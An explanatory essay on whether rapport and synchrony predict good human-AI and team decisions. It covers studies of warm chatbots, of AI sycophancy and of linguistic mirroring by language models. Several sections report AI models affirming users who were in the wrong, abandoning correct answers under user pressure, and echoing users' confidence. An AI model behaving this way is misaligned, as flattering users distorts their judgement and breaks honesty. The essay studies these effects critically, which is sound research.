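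The average loss removes more than half of the gain from rapport, and the loss with sadness cancels all of it. In the middle column, the person's judgement does not change, but the pair still does worse because more of the answers it starts from are wrong.

This example is an illustration rather than an estimate, because it combines invented acceptance rates with error rates from tests without human participants. It may also undercount the warm AI's errors that the user accepts. If many of its new errors repeat what the user already believes, the user will accept more than 60 per cent of them.

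A fair test of a likable AI needs to compare the human-AI pair with the most accurate version of the AI, not just with the likable one. In this example, a researcher who tested only the warm AI would report synergy, because the pair scored 0.763, against 0.726 for the AI and 0.70 for the person. But the original AI could have scored 0.80 by itself.

### Affirming what people have done

Sycophancy can also occur when there is no factual claim to agree with. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the chatbot contradicts the user but still tells them what they may want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, they measured it in 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

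They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because their chart for general advice questions shows each model's difference from a human rate of 39 per cent. If so, the models affirmed users nearly nine times in ten. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists. These people may be blunter than a friend. But the models also affirmed 51 per cent of Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong.

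Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone in a dilemma whose behaviour Reddit users had condemned, and read a reply that affirmed or criticised that behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an affirming or critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers on seven-point scales were after affirmation than after criticism.

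| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varied tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, varied source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless rated the affirming replies as better. In the two experiments that compared AI systems directly, they trusted the affirming AI 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

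The experiment that varied tone separated warmth from agreement. Its 804 participants read an affirming or a critical reply, written in either a warm, humanlike tone or a neutral, machinelike one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on whether they wanted to repair the conflict, and it did not change the effect of affirmation. Affirmation's effect on how right people felt was two points, give or take about a third of a point. The estimate for tone was presumably about as precise, so the researchers could have missed a small effect of tone, but not one close to two points.

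Affirmation may not explain the whole difference, because the other replies were critical and criticism may have made people feel less in the right. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral comparison because they had found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of poor judgement, although the standard there is the opinion of Reddit users.

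Warning people about sycophancy does not seem to help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about real conflicts. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not significantly change how right people felt (changes of −0.08 and −0.09) or their willingness to repair the conflict. The contrast between perceptions and influence is less sharp than the title suggests, since the effects on trust were also small.

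The warnings also didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, a feeling close to felt rapport. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may influence people through this feeling, which would explain why lowering their trust made so little difference, but they did not test the idea. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks. The conversations consistently felt good at the time, but the researchers saw no increase in intellectual humility or in connection to real-world relationships.

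### Do people prefer the less accurate system?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared liking and accuracy more directly. They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one was told to be strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. All four scored between 53 and 54 per cent on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version with no special instructions, 44.7 per cent for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

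In a separate study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of these versions. They liked the accuracy-first version least. It scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. People also found it less respectful, despite its instructions.

However, approval did not keep rising as accuracy fell. Participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, even though the strongly sycophantic version nearly always gave in to a persistent user. The ordinary version may already have been agreeable enough, since it sided with users' stated opinions 72 to 80 per cent of the time on tests where 50 per cent would be neutral. A high rating is therefore a poor guide to whether a system will keep to a correct answer under pressure.

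Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement. They also measured accuracy on test questions, but measured liking in discussions with no right answer. When another 198 people used the four versions for feedback on their emails, the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly among the versions.

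Developers can make the problem worse if they train on what users like. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI said that the small number of users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it. It also said that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably made the model more sycophantic.

### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

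Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest two reasons why warmth might reduce accuracy. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may learn from human writing to do the same. Human raters may also reward warm answers over correct ones during training. Neither reason makes a conflict between warmth and accuracy unavoidable, and the researchers propose rewarding both at once or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

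Warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate in an existing model. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to do so by steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The steering patterns for warmth and sycophancy overlapped, and reducing sycophancy made the model less warm even after the researchers mathematically removed the overlap.

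Shi and colleagues had partial success with training examples that resembled the test tasks. When all the examples were warm, one model's replies to people seeking counselling became slightly more empathetic, while its accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine stayed the same. But all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether they contradict their own beliefs. Matching the tone to the task, with a direct style for mathematics and a firm one for resisting users' opinions, reduced sycophancy in all three models, but the one that improved most still sided with the user about nine times in ten.

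Developers report less sycophancy in newer systems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought guidance from its Claude models, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The company then created training scenarios based on the ways users push back. In a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not claim that the new scenarios caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the models. It also did not measure warmth, so the new model may have been less sycophantic only because it was less warm.

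OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 friendlier in 2025 and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. However, the company described the changes as subtle, and its statement did not cover accuracy.

The replies in Cheng and colleagues' tone experiment show that an AI can tell someone warmly that they are wrong. Their estimates suggest that affirmation raised people's belief in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points when the style was neutral, but hardly at all when it was warm. A warm tone may therefore keep an AI from seeming less honest when it disagrees. The evidence for this is borderline, and warmth did not significantly reduce the other advantages of affirmation. People still thought the affirming replies were better and were more inclined to use the AI again.

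## Does synchrony predict good decisions in human teams?

People often like an agreeable AI at least as much as an accurate one, so their ratings of how an exchange felt are a poor measure of how well they decided. Researchers who study human teams have had similar trouble with questionnaires, and some have turned to synchrony as an implicit measure. Synchrony is a natural candidate because coordination is one component of rapport. *Investigating conversational dynamics* (2015) notes that researchers have linked matching behaviour, such as laughing or nodding when a partner does, to both rapport and better joint performance.

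But people can also be in sync because they have stopped questioning one another. Psychologists call this groupthink, in which the wish for unanimity overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. Synchrony predicts good decisions only if it is more common in teams that get the answer right than in teams that merely agree.

### How researchers compute synchrony

With two people, a researcher can correlate their heart rates, sometimes shifting one recording by a few seconds in case one person lags behind the other. For larger groups, some researchers treat the group as one system and use multidimensional recurrence quantification analysis (MdRQA), which counts how often the group returns to a similar joint state. *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony Predicts Group Cohesion* (Tomashin, Gordon and Wallot, 2022) explains the method with an invented example of three people and four moments.

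| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| Person B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| Person C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 |

Each column is a point in space, with one dimension per person. The first two moments are both (1, 1, 1), so the distance between them is zero. The third is (2, 3, 1), and its distance from the first is

$$\sqrt{(2-1)^2+(3-1)^2+(1-1)^2} \approx 2.2.$$

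The fourth moment is more than 100 away from each of the others. The researcher then picks a threshold, here 3, and counts two moments as a match if they are closer than that. A four-by-four grid compares every moment with itself and with every other moment. The first three moments match themselves and one another, which fills nine squares, and the fourth matches only itself, which fills one more. Ten of the 16 squares are full, so the recurrence rate is 62.5 per cent.

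Other scores describe the pattern of the matches. One is "laminarity", the share of matches that belong to a longer run. Here it is 90 per cent, because nine of the ten full squares have another full square directly above or below them. High laminarity means that the group tends to stay in a state for a while. With real data, researchers usually also add each person's readings from slightly later moments to each point, so that two moments match only if the signals were also changing in similar ways.

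The word "synchrony" is a little misleading here, because MdRQA measures how often a group's combination of readings recurs, whether or not the readings are alike. If one person's heart sped up exactly as another's slowed down, the pair would score as highly as two people whose heart rates rose and fell together. A group with very steady heart rates can also score highly, even if its members don't affect one another.

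A raw score therefore means little without a comparison. Researchers can shuffle each person's readings into a random order, but this destroys each heart's own rhythm along with any link between hearts. A stricter comparison uses false groups, made up of people who did the same task in different real groups. Their records keep each heart's rhythm and any reactions to the task itself, but the people did not do it together. Using this comparison, Tomashin and colleagues found that real groups had higher recurrence rates than false ones during a joint task (p = 0.033). The rates did not differ significantly while the real groups sat together quietly before the task.

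False groups cannot rule out every other cause of synchrony. If a loud noise startles one group, or an experimenter is rude to it, the members' heart rates may change together without any coordination between them.

### Heart rates and hidden facts

Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, used a task in which easy agreement leads to the wrong answer. Groups of three to six strangers had up to 15 minutes to choose the best of three candidates for a university post, weighing every attribute equally. The researchers had divided the facts about the candidates among the group members as follows.

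| Candidate | Good points everyone knew | Good points known to only one member | Bad points known to only one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Candidate A is the best, with six good points and no bad ones, but a group that discussed only what everyone already knew would choose B or C. Sharika and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 65 studies that used such tasks. Groups doing these tasks were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the facts.

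Chest straps recorded everyone's heart rate, and 44 groups gave usable data. Of these, 23 agreed on the right candidate. The researchers computed MdRQA scores and used a program to predict each group's result from what most of the five groups with the most similar scores had done. They set up the program with two-thirds of the groups, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with many different splits.

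| Information given to the program | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Heart rates during the discussion | 73.3% |
| Heart rates before the discussion | 60.0% |
| Length of discussion and size of group | 57.1% |
| Questionnaires after the discussion | 53.3% |
| Shuffled heart rates from the discussion | 50.0% |

Predicting success for every group would have been right 52 per cent of the time, so the questionnaires were almost useless as predictors. They asked about psychological safety (whether members felt able to take risks such as voicing an unpopular view), teamwork, and learning and well-being. Adding the answers to the heart data did not improve the predictions.

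This is the best evidence that an implicit measure can identify good decisions that people's own reports miss, but it is less secure than the published statistics suggest. Each test set held about 15 groups. Heart rates from the discussion typically predicted 11 of them correctly, and heart rates from before anyone had spoken predicted nine. The p-values for the comparisons are as small as 10⁻⁷⁸, but the calculation counts hundreds of overlapping splits of the same 44 groups as separate evidence. With 44 groups, the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way. Sharika and colleagues call for a replication with more groups.

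The result also does not show that successful groups were more synchronised. The program could use any difference in pattern, high or low, and the researchers had set each group's threshold so that a tenth of all pairs of moments counted as matches. The scores that helped most were laminarity and the recurrence rate within short stretches of the discussion. Both could partly reflect how steady each person's heart was. The shuffled data cannot rule this out, because shuffling removes that steadiness too. Researchers could check this by testing whether the members' separate heart records predict the outcome as well as the combined record does.

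Sharika and colleagues suggest that members of successful groups listened closely and felt safe enough to bring up facts that went against the general view, and that this attention synchronized their heart rates. They filmed the discussions, so they could test this by counting how many of the hidden facts each group brought up. Without that count, the synchrony might reflect something simpler, such as how lively the conversation was.

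### Cohesion without accuracy

Synchrony has a more established link with cohesion, the feeling of belonging to a united group. *Physiological and Behavioral Synchrony Predict Group Cohesion and Performance* (Gordon, Gilboa and colleagues, 2020) studied 51 groups of three as they drummed along to a tempo that was either steady or changed unpredictably. The researchers measured the time between each person's heartbeats and correlated these intervals between pairs of people. The average correlation was 0.14 for people in the same group and 0.05 for 9,732 false pairs from different groups. The task therefore produced a little synchrony by itself, and being in a group together produced more.

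Groups whose hearts were more synchronised felt more cohesive (p = 0.020). When improvising in a second task, they also hit their drums within 30 milliseconds of each other more often (p = 0.029). The paper's title calls this "performance", but it is itself a form of synchrony. Improvisation has no correct answer, so the task can't test whether synchronised groups make better decisions or agree on wrong ones.

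Tomashin and colleagues reanalysed the drumming data together with a second experiment, in which groups of three ranked 15 items by their value for survival after a plane crash. Synchrony during the tasks did not predict cohesion (p = 0.190), but the rise in synchrony from the quiet period beforehand did (p = 0.025). Groups that were more synchronised during the quiet period later felt less cohesive (p = 0.039), which may explain some of this link. The researchers did not test whether synchronised groups ranked the survival items better, so the study provides no evidence about accuracy.

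They also cite a meta-analysis that found heartbeat synchrony had a positive effect on group outcomes overall. Those outcomes include cohesion and commitment as well as performance, and the results varied with the task, so we cannot tell from the average whether synchronised groups make better decisions.

Shared arousal, which can be unpleasant, can also explain synchrony. Gordon and colleagues describe a study in which 51 groups of three built origami boats. Synchrony in skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was associated with tension and negative feelings, while synchrony in the muscles used for smiling was associated with cohesion. Another study they describe followed one group of four students through 18 meetings and found that synchrony in heart rate variability was associated with lower ratings of teamwork and productivity. One group is very little evidence, but the origami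 result is a good reason not to treat all bodily synchrony as a sign of rapport.

Synchrony may even go with less independent thinking. Streuber, Rogula and colleagues (2026), in *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction*, had 23 groups of three think of unusual uses for objects face to face, by video or in virtual reality. In groups whose members had more similar heart rate variability, people produced more ideas (a correlation of about 0.25) and more kinds of idea (0.33), but their ideas were less unusual (−0.25). The paper links synchrony to higher creativity in general, which doesn't account for the negative correlation.

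All three correlations are shaky. They were calculated as if the 69 participants were independent, although people in the same group shared a conversation. With 23 independent groups, even a correlation of 0.33 would not be significant. Face-to-face groups also produced the most ideas and had closer heart rhythms than video groups, which could make ideas and heart rhythms correlate without any direct link between them. When each setting was analyzed separately, heart synchrony correlated significantly only with the number of ideas in face-to-face groups. Streuber and colleagues add that people's breathing can synchronize when they talk, which affects their hearts, and that people may have moved less on video.

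### Brain activity and different kinds of teamwork

Reinero, Dikker and Van Bavel (2020), in *Inter-brain synchrony in teams predicts collective performance*, designed their experiment to account for the effect of a shared stimulus. They seated 174 students in groups of four and recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG) headsets. Half of the 44 groups worked as teams, using a shared document and a text chat. In the other half, people worked alone and competed, but they sat at the same table and did the same tasks at the same time. If synchrony came only from looking at the same material, it should have been related to performance in the same way in both halves.

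The researchers measured how consistently each pair's brain waves kept the same timing relative to each other, averaged this across the group, and calculated the change from an initial rest period. Teams were not significantly more synchronised than people working alone (p = 0.329). But more synchronised teams performed better, while synchrony did not predict performance among people working alone. This difference in how synchrony related to performance was significant (p = 0.002), and it disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the synchrony scores.

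They also asked people how much they liked, valued and felt connected to their group, which is close to felt rapport. These ratings did not predict performance (p = 0.600), even though the team exercises had raised them. In this experiment, an implicit measure predicted performance but people's reported feelings did not. With only 22 teams, though, the experiment could have missed a modest link between the ratings and performance.

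Only the last task, ranking items for survival in winter, required the teams to weigh up options together. In the others, they recalled details of a photograph, typed out a passage, thought of uses for a brick, unscrambled words and filled in a sudoku. The link between synchrony and performance varied from task to task. It may have arisen because synchrony was high when all four members were following the same chat and document, which would help with almost any shared work. Reinero and colleagues acknowledge that success could also have kept the teams engaged.

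*Physiologically-Informed Predictability of a Teammate's Future Actions Forecasts Team Performance* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found less in a very different task. Teams of three flew a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One person steered left and right, one steered up and down, and one controlled the speed. Each had a different view. The researchers analysed 17 teams, but most measures covered fewer because of equipment and recording problems.

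| Synchrony in | Teams | Link with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7 | Positive (p = 0.039) |
| Use of the controls | 17 | Negative, not significant (p = 0.072) |
| Pupil size | 14 | Not significant (p = 0.328) |
| Brain activity (EEG) | 9 | Not significant (p = 0.845) |

The speech result comes from seven teams and is one of four tests, so it could easily be due to chance. It is also hard to interpret because the score compares who is speaking at each instant. The score rises when people talk or fall silent at the same time, and orderly turn-taking would lower it. The null result for EEG is also weak evidence, since nine teams are too few to contradict Reinero and colleagues.

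The negative result for the controls, if real, makes sense for this task, because when a craft needs to turn left but not climb, one pilot should act while another waits. Many joint decisions are similar, because members contribute most when they know or notice different things.

Qin and colleagues propose predictability as a better measure. They trained a model to predict each pilot's next half-second of control from the other two pilots' behaviour and bodily signals, and found that teams with more predictable members passed more rings (p < 0.001, ten teams). But the model also used the spacecraft's path as an input. A well-flown craft probably needs smaller and more regular corrections, so good flying could make the pilots more predictable even if they understood one another no better.

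Teams whose pilots rated one another as more helpful passed fewer rings (p < 0.001), perhaps because people noticed help most when they were struggling.

### What partners need to share

None of these studies shows how synchrony would improve a decision, but a series of experiments on pairs shows more clearly what does. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), two people watched two brief displays of striped patches and each decided which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer. The researchers measured the sensitivity of each person and of the pair, meaning how sharply their answers improved as the difference in contrast grew.

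In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar sensitivity did better together than the better member did alone (p < 0.001). This is synergy, which is rare when people work with AI. Bahrami and colleagues explain it by supposing that partners tell each other how confident they are. Confidence here means the strength of what a person saw divided by the noise in their vision. If the pair adds up the two partners' confidence and goes with the stronger side, its sensitivity is

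$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two members' sensitivities. Two equally good partners therefore gain about 41 per cent. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the gain over the better one shrinks to 6 per cent. If one is only 30 per cent as sensitive, the pair does 8 per cent worse than its better member. The break-even point is $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41 per cent.

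The pair can do worse than its better member because each person expresses confidence on their own scale. The weaker partner's confidence contains as much random noise as the stronger partner's but less information, and the pair gives both the same weight. If the partners could tell each other what they saw and, separately, how reliable their eyesight was, the pair's sensitivity would be $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$, which is never lower than the better member's.

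A second experiment tested this by secretly adding noise to one partner's display. Pairs with unequal displays no longer reliably outperformed their better member, and most did worse than that member when one partner's sensitivity was below 40 per cent of the other's. In a third experiment, partners saw each other's choices and then learned the right answer but could not talk, and they did no better than their better member. In a fourth, they could talk but never learned the right answer, and they still outperformed their better member (p = 0.022). The gains came from communicating how confident each partner was.

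Smooth interaction may not be necessary for good joint decisions. *Does interaction matter?* describes earlier work in which taking the more confident person's answer produced a gain without the two ever interacting. This rule depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy, which it usually is for simple visual judgements. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites studies by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which pairs did worse than individuals when confidence was misleading. This could happen to a pair working on the bat-and-ball puzzle if the partner who wrongly answers ten cents is the more confident one.

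*Coming to Terms* (Fusaroli and colleagues, 2012) examined how the pairs in this visual task talked. *Joint perceptual decision-making* (Abney, Dale and colleagues, 2014), a later article that Fusaroli co-wrote, describes the method. The researchers transcribed the conversations of 16 pairs and found 35 types of expression for confidence, such as variations on seeing something or being sure. They then measured how likely each person was to reuse their partner's words from the previous joint decision, first counting all words and then only confidence expressions.

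Pairs that matched each other's expressions of confidence gained more from working together, and so did pairs that settled on a small shared set of them. Matching across all words did not help, and Abney and colleagues report that it went with smaller gains. This fits the explanation that partners benefit from comparing confidence. If they consistently use the same terms for how sure they are, they can tell who is more confident. Repeating a partner's other words doesn't help them make that comparison, and may take the place of saying something new.

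This is a reason for caution about general measures of similarity in language. Linguistic style matching, one of the best known, scores how similarly two speakers use function words such as pronouns and articles. A pair who echoed each other would score well whether or not what they echoed was useful to the decision.

However, one general measure did predict success in these conversations. Abney and colleagues describe a further analysis that recorded only when each person started and stopped speaking. Pairs gained more when the two partners' speech and pauses were clustered in similar ways across short and long timescales, and this similarity was greater in the second half of the experiment. The researchers interpret it as a sign of well-coordinated turn-taking that helps partners share information. But this analysis and the one of confidence expressions used the same small set of conversations.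 Neither changed how people talked, so pairs that were already deciding well may have found it easier to settle into a common vocabulary and rhythm.

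## What does synchrony with an AI show?

A chatbot has no heartbeat or brain waves, so researchers cannot use two of the main measures of synchrony in human teams. They can still record the user's heart rate, but that measures one person's arousal, not alignment between partners. They can also measure synchrony in language, timing, and movement (if the AI controls a robot or an avatar), or synchrony among the humans in a team that includes an AI.

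Timing means little in a typed chat. A person's pause before replying may signal doubt or thought, but a chatbot's pause depends mostly on its hardware and the length of its answer, and a designer can change it. In the German closeness experiment, people felt closer to their partners even though waiting times were random. Language is easier to study because every chat leaves a transcript.

### Matching a user's words

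Linguistic style matching relies on function words because people choose them with little thought and use them whatever the topic. For one class of these words, such as articles, the score is

$$\text{LSM} = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the percentages of each speaker's words that belong to the class. Suppose articles make up 6 per cent of a user's words and 9 per cent of a chatbot's. The score for articles is 1 − 3/15 = 0.80. If personal pronouns make up 12 per cent of the user's words and 4 per cent of the chatbot's, the score for pronouns is 1 − 8/16 = 0.50, and the average of the two is 0.65. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, average nine classes: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers such as "some".

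The score is unreliable for short messages. Someone who types "fix this paragraph please" uses no articles, so the score for articles is zero whether they make up 2 or 12 per cent of the chatbot's reply. The score also does not show who adapted to whom. In the pronoun example, it would rise from 0.50 to 1 whether the chatbot tripled its use of pronouns to match the user or the user cut theirs to match the chatbot.

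Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested whether people like a chatbot that adapts its style to theirs. In the study, 162 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot about everyday topics for ten minutes. One version kept a "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal" style. Before each reply from the other version, a program analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction for the chatbot, such as to adopt a casual and friendly tone.

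People rated the adaptive chatbot as less adaptive than the fixed one (3.74 vs. 4.14 out of 5, p = 0.003). They also found it less satisfying (p = 0.009) and less personal (p = 0.046). Ratings of rapport and trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.093 and p = 0.056).

Brandt and Wang call this a paradox because they consider the adaptive version objectively better at matching. But the average matching score did not differ between the two versions. Matching declined over the chat with the fixed version and held steadier with the adaptive one, but this difference was small. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to much closer matching. It provides stronger evidence that people's sense of being adapted to can differ from measured matching.

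The researchers suggest that the shifts in style made the chatbot seem incoherent, but they did not test this. The instructions may also have been too crude to improve on what the language model was already doing, since these models tend to pick up a user's style without being told to.

Rapport did vary with the chatbot's picture, a feature unrelated to language. People who designed the picture reported more rapport than those who chose a ready-made one (3.96 against 3.53, p = 0.013), although neither group differed significantly from people whose chatbot had no picture.

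### Mirroring by design

The main objection to treating synchrony with an AI as a sign of shared understanding is that a designer can make the AI mirror its user. When two people fall into the same rhythm or vocabulary, at least one of them has usually been paying attention to the other, but a program can produce the same alignment by copying the user.

In a 2005 virtual reality experiment by Bailenson and Yee, a computer-controlled figure tried to persuade students to accept a campus security rule. The figure copied some students' head movements after a four-second delay, and with other students it replayed a different person's movements. Students found the mimicking figure more persuasive and rated it more favourably, though most did not notice the copying. The program only replayed movements, so its synchrony with the students did not show that it understood them.

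Bartkowski, Nowak and colleagues (2023), in *In Sync*, ran a similar experiment with a robot that looked nothing like a person: a flexible, metre-long rod on a stand. It either followed the movements of a participant's upper body or moved in a simple or random pattern. The 51 participants reported more trust in the robot when it moved in sync with them, but they did not risk more money on it in a trust game. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on how much they risked. Still, the result resembles those for friendly chatbots, which often improved people's ratings without changing their choices.

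Language models mirror people's language even without being designed to. Blevins and colleagues had 16 models take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, then compared the models' replies with the original human replies and with random lines. The models matched the other speaker's function words better than random lines did in 44 of 48 tests. They reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than the human replies did in 79 per cent of tests, but matched function words more closely than the human replies did in only 10 to 56 per cent, depending on the class of function word.

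The researchers suspect that this matching comes from the models' early training, in which they learn to continue documents in a consistent style. People adapt to one another partly for social reasons, but a model can produce the same pattern without them. Blevins and colleagues warn that humanlike matching will probably lead users to trust models more, even when the models are unreliable.

Some apparent matching may not be adaptation. One large model seemed to match people's use of quantifiers especially well, but it used few whether or not the previous line contained one. Most lines contained none, so the model often matched them by default.

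Mirroring could be especially harmful when a chatbot mirrors the user's confidence. In Bahrami and colleagues' visual task, pairs benefited from comparing how sure each person was. If a user writes "it's definitely the second one" and the chatbot answers "definitely", its wording may reflect the user's confidence rather than the strength of its own evidence. The two would then score well for matching expressions of confidence, but the user would have learned nothing about which of them was more likely to be right.

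Alignment and understanding can go together. A model may adopt a user's term for a medical symptom because it has correctly identified what the user means, and using the same term can then prevent confusion. But a model may also repeat the term without correctly identifying the symptom, so repetition alone is weak evidence of understanding.

### The user's side of the conversation

One reply to this objection is to measure only the user's adaptation and ignore the AI's. The user hasn't been programmed to match the AI, so their adaptation may still reveal something about how they see it.

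This requires a score that separates the two directions. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, compared how often a reply contains a feature when the message before it does with how often replies contain it overall:

$$P(\text{in reply} \mid \text{in previous message}) - P(\text{in reply}).$$

If a user writes a negation such as "not" in 30 per cent of messages overall, but in 40 per cent of those that follow a chatbot message containing one, the user's score is 0.10. Blevins calculated this score for real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages and, for comparison, for two collections of English conversations between people. The table shows the average scores for English.

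| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to people, everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People to people, technical support | about 0.02 | about 0.10 |

ChatGPT adapted more than its users did in all eight languages. Users adapted to it about as much as people adapt to one another, which supports measuring the users' side of the conversation.

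However, the score depends on how often the other side uses the feature. If $q$ is the share of the other side's messages that contain it, the score can be rewritten as

$$(1-q)\,\bigl[P(\text{in reply} \mid \text{in previous message}) - P(\text{in reply} \mid \text{not in previous message})\bigr].$$

Suppose a user writes "not" in 50 per cent of messages that follow a chatbot's "not" and in 20 per cent of other messages. If half the chatbot's replies contain "not", the user's score is 0.15, but if 95 per cent of them do, the score is only 0.015, even though the user adapts in the same way.

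ChatGPT's replies tend to be long, so most of them probably contain the most common function words. This leaves users little room to score highly, which may partly explain the difference between their scores and ChatGPT's. It also makes the similarity between users' scores and those of human pairs harder to interpret. Matching nouns may only mean that the chatbot stayed on topic, since a long answer to a question about a contract will almost certainly contain the word "contract". The conversations also involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

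Even an accurate score would not show why a user had adapted. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review experiments in which a partner names a picture with one of two suitable words, such as "coach" or "bus", and the participant later names the same picture. Participants reused the partner's word more often when they believed the partner was a child or a non-native speaker rather than a native adult. They also reused a computer's words more often when a start-up screen presented it as basic rather than advanced, although it behaved identically in both cases.

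Wu and Cai's explanation is that people try harder to be understood by a partner they consider less capable. A user may therefore adopt a chatbot's vocabulary because they doubt it will understand them otherwise, not because they feel rapport with it. Wu and Cai expect this pattern to weaken with current language models, because people generally no longer see them as poor users of language. They cite a study of spoken conversation in which people copied a partner's sentence structure less when they believed the partner was artificial.

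The same amount of adaptation could thus reflect doubt in one user and ease in another, so researchers would need to know what each user believes about the AI to interpret that adaptation. They would also need to compare how users adapt after the AI's right and wrong answers. A user who adopts the AI's wording equally after both may be easy to influence, but is not showing that they can tell good advice from bad.

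### Moving in step with a robot

Robots make it possible to study synchrony in movement. In *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) had 22 members of the public search a large room for damaged gas pipes with two small wheeled robots. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes. Afterwards, these participants trusted the robots less than the others did (60.5 per cent against 81.1 per cent on the trust scale).

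The researchers tracked everyone's movements and compared the speeds of person and robot whenever they were within two metres of each other. Their measure, cross-approximate entropy, is higher when the patterns in the two speed records are less alike, which means less synchrony. They calculated its change from the first three minutes to the period after the sixth, when contact had been restored. For participants with uninterrupted contact, they compared the first and second halves of the task. They then correlated the change in entropy with the change in trust for the 20 participants with usable recordings.

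| | Red robot | Blue robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact interrupted | −0.42 (p = 0.23) | −0.65 (p = 0.04) |
| Contact uninterrupted | 0.18 (p = 0.61) | 0.34 (p = 0.34) |

A negative correlation means that people who fell further out of step with a robot lost more trust. Only one of the four correlations was significant. If there were no real link, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 19 per cent of the time. The significant correlation also comes from only ten people, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about −0.91 to −0.03. Webb and colleagues point out that most participants worked more with the blue robot, which could explain why its result was stronger. That explanation is reasonable, but the result needs repeating with more people.

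Hidden experimenters also controlled the robots, so any coordination was partly between two people. An autonomous robot might produce a different pattern.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, use this experiment to propose that robots monitor synchrony during missions such as search and rescue. A system could class a person's movement with a robot as "synchronized", "nominal" or "asynchronous" and combine this with other evidence to estimate trust. A loss of synchrony might be an early sign that trust was falling. They also suggest that moving in step could help a robot rebuild trust.

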